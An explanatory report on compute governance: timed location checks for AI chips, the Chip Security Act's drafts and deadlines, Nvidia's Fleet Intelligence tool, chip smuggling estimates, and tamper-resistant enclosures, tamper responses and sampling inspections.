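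Suppose someone moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the messages. The chip's internet address still looks Malaysian. But Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so the detour adds at least 25 milliseconds to the round trip over ordinary fibre, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur will measure the extra delay.

Jager doubted that timing could reliably expose a relay between two phones. A phone payment should work only over a few metres, which a radio signal covers in billionths of a second, and the phones' own unpredictable delays are much longer. The distances are far larger when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, and an error of one millisecond adds only 100 km.

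The challenge must be unpredictable. If a landmark used a random-number generator as poor as the MIFARE Classic's, the chip in Shenzhen could sign every possible challenge in advance, and the computer in Kuala Lumpur could return the right signature at once. A challenge of 128 random bits has far too many possible values to sign in advance.

A location check locates a chip's key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside. If the owner extracts the key and copies it to a computer near the landmark, that computer can answer in less than a millisecond while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A more accurate clock or more landmarks wouldn't prevent this.

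A passing result shows only that the chip was near its approved site at the time of the check. A server can be flown from Malaysia to China in an afternoon, so with monthly checks it could go unnoticed there for nearly a month. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network, so timing alone can't show that a chip has moved or find one that has gone missing.

### How many chips go missing

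The estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 equals about 56,000 per quarter. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in one three-month period, which would be about 33,000 chips, assuming $30,000 each. The two figures come from different methods and periods but are of the same order of magnitude.

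Criminal cases account for only a small part of this. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plan to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, so these may have been complete servers. The editorial also describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

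Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Attestation would work well against smugglers who use false labels to pass off dummy servers as real ones, because a dummy has no key and can't answer a challenge. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally and then sends them on. Smugglers mostly exploit paperwork and brief inspections, and nothing in the published cases suggests that they extract keys from chips.

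But they can leave the challenges unanswered, and the chips will work just as well in China as they did before. If the Malaysian company's 1,000 chips all stop responding, the Commerce Department may learn of it within days instead of months, and can refuse the company any more chips. That threat deters a cloud provider that wants to keep growing, but not a shell company that has already closed.

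Some chips that have not been smuggled will also be silent because they have broken down, lost their connection or are sitting in a warehouse until a building is finished. If 1 per cent of a million monitored chips were silent at any time for these reasons, that would be 10,000 chips, as many as in the largest smuggled shipments Grunewald describes. Investigators would have to look for groups of chips that go silent together, and smugglers could respond by moving chips a few at a time.

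### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The main commercial tool of this kind was optional for customers when it launched. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* notes that Nvidia officially presented it as a way for large cloud companies to manage their equipment. The headline of Nvidia's launch post calls it "opt-in". Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reports that it tracks the chips' location and has no kill switch.

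Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In May 2026, Nvidia said customers could use the tool to see where their GPUs are, monitor the hardware's condition, and check the chips' integrity with cryptography. The tool is free and open source, so customers can see what information leaves their data centre, but a dishonest owner can also change the code before running it. A regulator should therefore rely only on statements that the chip itself has signed. A location that the software takes from the internet address, for example, would still be wrong if the owner routed messages through Kuala Lumpur.

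On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool would become mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits, and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came the day before congressional hearings on how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departs from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

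Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a serious trial, but smugglers are thought to have moved more than four times as many chips in two years. The new requirement will add many more GPUs, but as announced it applies to neoclouds, and a shell company can avoid it by presenting itself as another kind of buyer.

Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, as saying that his company will promise to use the tool if that helps get its shipments approved. The customers who accept monitoring most readily will be those who need a regulator's goodwill for their next order, and they are probably not the ones who would resell their chips to China.

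### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make checks like these a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. The first text, in the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required exported chips to have, within 180 days, mechanisms that "implement location verification".

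Later versions gave the government more choice and more time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the text that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to make sure that somebody can reliably verify whether an exported data-centre chip has gone to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. The department could accept several kinds of mechanism:

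- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic attestations by a US company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

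In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement about its own stock rather than a signature from a chip, so a large American cloud company could probably comply without changing its hardware. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from such a company in Ireland but require timed location checks from a new firm in Malaysia.

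The main deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

| Deadline | Duty or power of the Commerce Department |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then once a year for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are necessary |
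| Up to two years after an assessment | Require the stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the first requirement would take effect by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman says these periods are far too long and blames industry pressure. In the 2025 version, the first assessment of stronger mechanisms was due after one year and the department had to act on it, but now the department may choose not to act. She also objects that audits need only be "periodic" and wants random inspections as well, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

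The requirement to report tampering has become weaker too. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the final rule had to require companies to tell the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, including when there was evidence that somebody had disabled, deceived or bypassed the mechanism. In the June text, the rule "may include" this requirement. The change matters for chips that don't respond, because companies would have had to report a missing reply. Both versions give companies a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism first.

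The June text addresses deliberate attacks mainly through the later assessments, which must examine how easily people could tamper with each method and estimate the cost of doing so "at-scale". This is the right thing to assess when a device's owner may be the attacker, and the certificates on payment chips don't cover it. But the first estimate would be due a year after the department's deadline for choosing its first mechanisms.

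### The bill's position on kill switches

The June version of the bill doesn't oblige the department to require kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit them either. Under one clause, nothing in the act may be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) Another clause preserves the department's other powers under export law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, overstates the first clause when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

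The act would not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first checks would probably use keys and security features that chips already have. The act also would not direct the department to apply any of these rules to chips inside the United States. A chip sold to an American buyer and then smuggled straight to China might therefore never have had a location check set up.

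The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left the department unable to use its other export powers to deal with competition from foreign chips without such mechanisms. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### Whether location checks are feasible

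FDD Action (2026), which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that the bill would make export controls more effective. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they don't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the official record reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

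Supporters also expect the checks to be cheap. Transformer cites IAPS research suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed worldwide, at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most little more than 1 per cent of the $1 billion in chips that reportedly reached China in three months. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. Petrie, who also designed several of the licensing schemes, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the chips already contain the key for such checks.

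The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, disagrees. In July 2025, the SIA and others, including the industry group TechNet, wrote to the House committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome". They asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and warned that the bill might cost too much without achieving its goals. In March 2026, the SIA described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

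The H100 demonstration makes it hard to defend calling the basic technique "infeasible". "Untested" is fairer, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how many compliant chips would fail the check in a large, busy network, or how long the keys would stay secret once thousands of owners had a reason to extract them. The later versions of the bill meet part of the SIA's demand by requiring the department to study feasibility and cost and consult the industry before choosing its mechanisms.

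The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location verification could make American chips, and the systems that depend on them, less secure. Any new function that answers outside messages could contain a mistake. But a timed reply reveals only the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark, not its exact position, and the landmark doesn't need access to the data on the chip. The risk also depends on how location is checked, since an audit adds no code to the chip.

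Customers may object even to a harmless check. Transformer describes the concern that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, leaving the United States with less influence. At the time, Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity, so buyers had no equivalent to switch to. If that changes, a location check will cost Nvidia more sales and cover fewer of the world's chips.

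Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the bill's requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but whenever the technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill recalling private conversations, so his account is weak evidence by itself. It became more plausible 18 days later, when Nvidia made its own location tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds.

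### The defence bill in December 2026

The act was close to becoming law by early December. In July, reports emerged that the Senate would add it to the National Defense Authorization Act with two other bills aimed at China. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who accused the United States of "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and technology. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

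House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three bills in the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported the next day that the text might appear within the week. The final deadlines and reporting duties could still differ from those in the June version.

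One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Transformer predicted in 2025 that relaxing export controls on certain Nvidia chips would reduce demand for smuggled ones. A ban would increase that demand, because buyers in China with no prospect of a legal supply would pay smugglers more. The checks would then matter more, and defeating them would be more profitable.

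Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under it, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. A smuggler could then no longer defeat the scheme by leaving the chip's challenges unanswered.

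## Detecting and responding to tampering by the owner

If a chip won't run without a licence, an owner who can't get one has a reason to open it and look for a way around the check. Banks have dealt with a milder version of this problem for decades by keeping their most valuable keys in small computers that erase the keys when somebody breaks in. The designers of flexHEG want a similar enclosure around each AI chip and its guarantee processor. But a bank's computer is worth attacking only for its keys, whereas an AI chip may still be able to compute after its keys are erased.

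### How a bank's security module protects its keys

A hardware security module stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers, for instance to check a customer's PIN at a cash machine. IBM's 4758, a plug-in card from the late 1990s, was the first to reach the top level of the US government's standard for such devices. It and its successors combine several defences:

- A mesh surrounds the circuit board. In the 4758, fine conducting lines zigzag through a flexible sheet, and a circuit inside measures them constantly. A drill that cuts a line or joins two lines changes the reading. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so somebody scraping the resin away has trouble seeing where the lines run.
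- Sensors measure temperature, voltage and radiation. Extreme cold, for example, makes memory hold its contents for longer after the power goes off, which could give an attacker time to read a key.
- A battery keeps the mesh and sensors working when the card has no other power.
- If a reading leaves the permitted range, the module erases its master key. It can leave its other data in place, because it has encrypted them with that key, and erasing 32 bytes is much faster than erasing a whole disk.

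Some newer designs measure the mesh's capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge) or send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and check the echo for changes. Petrie and Aarne note that the developers of one radio prototype had tested it only against metal probes.

The current version of the US standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, and level 3 requires the module to erase its keys when somebody opens a cover. At level 4, the module must detect penetration from any direction, erase its keys at once, and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a top-level rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines.

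### What the record of modules and payment terminals is worth

The best-known attack on the 4758 left its enclosure untouched. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found a flaw in the software that IBM supplied for banks. A dishonest employee with one particular permission could extract the module's keys using about 20 minutes of access to it, two days of computing and a circuit board costing about $1,000. IBM fixed the flaw with a software update a few months later.

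Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the devices now at the top level, though they think it is unclear how well these would withstand an attack by a state. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge them. The devices' record also comes from settings that favour the defender, such as a bank that keeps its modules in a guarded building and wants them to work. The attackers there are thieves and dishonest staff, who have little time and must avoid notice, whereas an owner who wants to defeat her own AI chips has ample time and no need to hide what she is doing from the people around her.

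Payment terminals are a closer parallel, because a bank has to rely on a device in somebody else's shop. They too contain meshes, switches and a battery, and erase their keys when somebody opens them. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, examined two models that were common in British shops and had passed security evaluations. With cheap tools and access to the terminal, they could record card details and PINs without triggering the tamper response, because the data travelled unencrypted through a part of the terminal that the mesh didn't protect. A criminal could have used the data to make counterfeit magnetic-stripe cards. Banks could prevent this by issuing cards that encrypt the PIN exchange and hold chip data that are useless on a magnetic stripe.

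In both Cambridge attacks, the mesh worked as intended, but the secret leaked another way. An AI chip runs far more complicated software than a bank's module and has far more external wires.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

A module that depends on a battery stops protecting its keys when the battery runs out, so designers usually make it erase them first. Erasing the keys is inconvenient for a bank and expensive for someone storing 10,000 AI chips in a warehouse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which the key doesn't exist while the power is off.

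The method relies on small differences between enclosures that no manufacturer can control or copy exactly. These make the enclosure a physical unclonable function, or PUF. It could work like this:

1. When the device starts, it measures the electrical properties of the mesh at many points.
2. It turns the readings into a string of bits, corrects small errors and calculates a key from the result.
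3. It uses the key to decrypt the data or firmware it needs.
4. While it runs, the same circuit monitors the mesh and erases the key and the decrypted data if the readings change.

Drilling through the mesh while the power is off permanently changes the readings. At the next start, the device calculates the wrong key, and its data stay unreadable. The device needs no battery because it has no stored key to erase.

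The error correction must tolerate heat and ageing but not drilling. For example, heat and ageing might alter up to 10 of a mesh's 200 measuring points, while a drilled hole might alter 40. A device that corrects up to 20 errors would recover its key after a hot summer but not after drilling. If it corrected only 5, heat and ageing would disable honest owners' chips. If it corrected 50, an attacker could drill a hole without losing the key.

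Many chips already contain PUFs based on their memory cells, but O’Gara and colleagues point out that these don't protect the rest of the chip against tampering. Even if the PUF is built into the enclosure, its key must pass through wires and registers to be used, and a fine probe or a laser might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the mesh. They add that calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure still needs active sensors during operation.

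### Why evidence is enough for the past but not the future

If a government has promised not to train any model above a certain size, and its chips keep signed records of their work, an inspector who finds the enclosures intact in December can rely on the records up to then. If somebody has opened an enclosure, she can't trust that chip's records, but she has caught the tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed.

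If the government decides in January to break its promise openly, it can open its chips, remove the limits and start the forbidden training run. The inspectors will find out, but the chips will keep computing. To limit future use, the enclosure must make the chip useless before the owner bypasses the check. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the proposal, required this even against sophisticated physical tampering.

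CNAS separates owners in a similar way. In what it calls a covertly adversarial setting, an owner will spend a lot on an attack but wants to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't care about being caught, so tamper evidence deters owners only in the first setting.

Erasing keys also achieves less on an AI chip than in a bank. Without its signing key, the chip can't send false reports, but its arithmetic circuits still work. A designer could encrypt the firmware or calibration data that the chip needs to run, so that erasing the key would stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could get every disabled chip working again after obtaining the firmware just once, for example from a disloyal employee at the manufacturer.

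That leaves physical damage. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways in which a chip could disable itself:

- Capacitors that charge up during normal operation could send a destructive voltage through critical parts. Manufacturers could add them without changing the chip.
- Antifuses are tiny gaps that a high voltage permanently connects. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only if the right ones are open. This requires a new chip design.
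- Nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip, could burn through the circuits after a small electrical pulse. This is the most experimental of the three.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest acid and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip. Whatever the method, an attacker will try to disable the trigger first, so Petrie and Aarne propose using many separate sensors, each able to trigger the response on its own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading security blocks across the chip for the same reason.

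A tamper response can be useful even if it sometimes fails. If it destroys a share q of the chips that an owner opens, she needs N/(1 − q) chips to get N unrestricted ones. At $30,000 per chip, 10,000 unrestricted chips would require 12,500 chips and cost $375 million if the response destroys one in five, but would require 100,000 chips and cost $3 billion if it destroys nine in ten. However, q will fall as her technicians learn from the chips they ruin.

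### Heat, data and repairs

A plug-in security card uses a few tens of watts at most, so its maker can seal it in resin. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to get out through the enclosure.

The mesh can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling equipment too, air or liquid has to cross the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it for a probe, and radio measurements to detect any change in the foam. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure and a heat exchanger in the wall.

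Data must also pass in and out of the enclosure. A bank's module exchanges short messages with a server, whereas an H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory and up to 900 gigabytes a second to and from neighbouring chips. Any data that leaves the enclosure unencrypted can be intercepted in the way that defeated the payment terminals, and encryption at these speeds uses computing power. Manufacturers have sacrificed protection for speed before. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, notes that Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, once protected its memory against replayed data. Intel removed the feature because it slowed the processor down. Such protection matters for limits on AI chips because an owner would replay old data to restore a used-up computing allowance.

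Repairs may be the hardest problem to solve by engineering alone, because a technician has to open the box just as an attacker would. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. If 300 of these faults had required hands-on repair, that would be one repair for every 2,880 chip-days, and a sealed rack of 72 chips would need opening about every 40 days.

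The designers can choose how much to put inside each enclosure, but every size has drawbacks:

| What the enclosure surrounds | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | The manufacturer can add it early, and an attacker probably needs advanced tools | It has to fit under or around the cooling, and more of the data needs encryption |
| A server tray or rack | It can follow standard sizes and needs less adaptation to each chip | It needs more repairs, and one successful attack exposes many chips |
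| A whole data centre | The servers need little or no change | The boundary is very long, and staff have to cross it every day |

A rack could postpone repairs by including a few spare chips and switching off any chip that fails, much as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where all the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

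Protection must also start before the chips reach the data centre, because a smuggler may open them on the way. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the sensors powered during shipment, and compare this to refrigerated transport for food.

### False alarms

An AI chip that burns out its own circuits when it detects tampering can't be used again, whereas a bank that loses the keys in one module can reload them from a backup. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips.

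The harm from false alarms depends on whether they are independent. Suppose one chip in 1,000 destroys itself by mistake each year, independently of the others. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then lose 100 a year, or about two a week. At $30,000 a chip, that is $3 million a year on hardware worth $3 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the purchase price over three years. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be a significant burden in typical cases, and this is well below that. Two extra interruptions a week would also matter little in a cluster that, like Meta's, already stops eight or nine times a day.

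Alarms with a common cause are much more dangerous than isolated ones. If the cooling fails on a hot afternoon, thousands of chips may exceed their temperature limit within minutes. A faulty batch of sensors or a bad firmware update could have the same effect. A saboteur who has learned what triggers the response could also deliberately set it off in many chips at once. If an error like the one with London's Oyster cards made 40,000 chips destroy themselves, it would cost $1.2 billion.

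A designer can reduce this risk by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The chip might only shut down until somebody inspects it if it detects an unusual temperature, but it would destroy itself if several lines of the mesh were cut. An attacker will then look for a method that produces only the weaker evidence.

### Inspecting a random sample

Where tamper evidence is enough, somebody has to look for it, and nobody can examine 100,000 chips closely. Inspectors can check a random sample instead. If the owner has altered a fraction p of the devices, each device the inspectors pick has a chance of 1 − p of being intact. The chance that n devices all look intact is therefore

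(1 − p)ⁿ

if an inspection always detects an alteration. With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the fraction altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the sample is a small part of it. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the figures are:

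| Altered chips | Chance that 300 inspections find nothing | Inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 per cent) | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1,000 (1 per cent) | 5 per cent | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1 per cent) | 74 per cent | About 3,000 |

Sampling suits AI chips because a large training run needs thousands of them. An owner who alters 100 chips will probably escape detection, but gains only 100 chips' worth of computing. Sampling would be useless for offline money, where one altered wallet among 50 million can be enough for a large fraud. It is also a poor defence against the theft of a secret, such as a trained model, because an attacker can take it from a single device.

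The formula optimistically assumes that inspectors always detect an alteration. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of finding nothing in the second row rises from 5 to 22 per cent, and they need about 600 inspections to bring it back to 5 per cent. If the owner has found a way to open and reseal the enclosure without a trace, more inspections will not help. Petrie and Aarne cite research suggesting that people can defeat some of the seals used to monitor nuclear material. They think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing, especially if cameras run all day and several kinds of seal protect each device.

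The owner can also keep altered devices away from the inspectors. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to report a few as "lost". If 2 per cent of chips are normally missing or under repair, inspectors who ask for 300 will find about 6 unavailable, give or take 2 or 3, so three altered chips among them would hardly stand out. Inspectors could insist on seeing the remains of broken chips and count any unexplained absence as a failure. They must also choose the sample themselves and give little warning, as Rehman argued about audits under the Chip Security Act.

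Employees could also reveal tampering. A company that alters 1,000 chips needs technicians, any of whom might talk, so Petrie and Aarne expect the company to involve only a few trusted employees. But they mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

### Attackers with a government's resources

A state that wants to defeat the protections on its own chips can keep them for years, destroy as many as it likes and, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, assign thousands of specialists to the work if it no longer needs secrecy. It may also have helped design the enclosure, since each side of an international agreement would want a say in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a participant could steer the design towards a subtle weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser.

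Chip makers need microscopes and ion beams to find faults in their own products. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these instruments also help attackers and are getting cheaper. They cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards had no enclosure to get through, but the reports suggest that people will modify chips in bulk when it is profitable.

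The short useful life of AI chips helps the defender a little. O'Gara and colleagues put it at about three years, so an attack that takes four may arrive too late, provided that the next generation doesn't have the same weakness. It could, since the flaw behind the EUCLEAK attack survived in Infineon's products for about 14 years. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest using several different designs, an idea that Jager considered for offline wallets.

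The flexHEG designers have become more cautious about tamper resistance. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) aimed for hardware that would resist tampering even by states. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". They couldn't estimate the cost of such an attack per device, which is the figure that matters most to an owner with thousands of chips.

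*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, co-written by RAND researcher Lennart Heim, lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research. It concludes that security features built into chips and monitoring devices attached to them will probably both be possible to circumvent until that research makes substantial progress. It therefore combines these measures with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which don't depend on the hardware.

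O'Gara and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. Much of the research on tamper protection deals with smartcards and other low-power chips, and nobody has tested the existing methods extensively on the kind of chip that trains AI models.

CNAS was more optimistic, but its estimate of 18 months to four years assumes leading chip firms take part. It wanted the government to encourage them by promising access to export markets. In December 2024, CNAS again recommended public funding and export licences that depend on a chip's security features.

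Some of these publications share authors, so their judgements are not fully independent. Petrie also co-wrote the workshop paper, Aarne also co-wrote the first CNAS report, and Gabriel Kulp co-wrote both the workshop paper and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The publications broadly agree that the best current enclosures would stop most attackers but not a determined state. No published test has yet shown whether this is right.

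The Flashbots post makes the strongest case for optimism, arguing that many past failures of trusted hardware happened because few customers wanted high security, not because it was impossible. The bank modules support this to some extent, since their makers had demanding customers and built enclosures that nobody has publicly broken. AI companies may create similar demand because they want to protect their trained models from theft. Petrie and Aarne expect the industry to develop tamper resistance for this purpose. But a company that buys an enclosure to keep thieves out won't try to defeat it and may want a way to open it for repairs, while a regulator would need an enclosure that also keeps the company out.

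Tamper evidence alone is a more realistic goal for the next few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model, which relies on inspections and seals to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, a small part of a flexHEG project that they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million. Tamper evidence alone would not solve the problem of an owner who cheats openly.

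Even the easier version has received little funding. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but that none were active when the post appeared. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures a chip's power use, so it provides little evidence of whether an enclosure would keep anyone out. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of AI chips already on sale, which would start to produce that kind of evidence before anyone builds a new enclosure.
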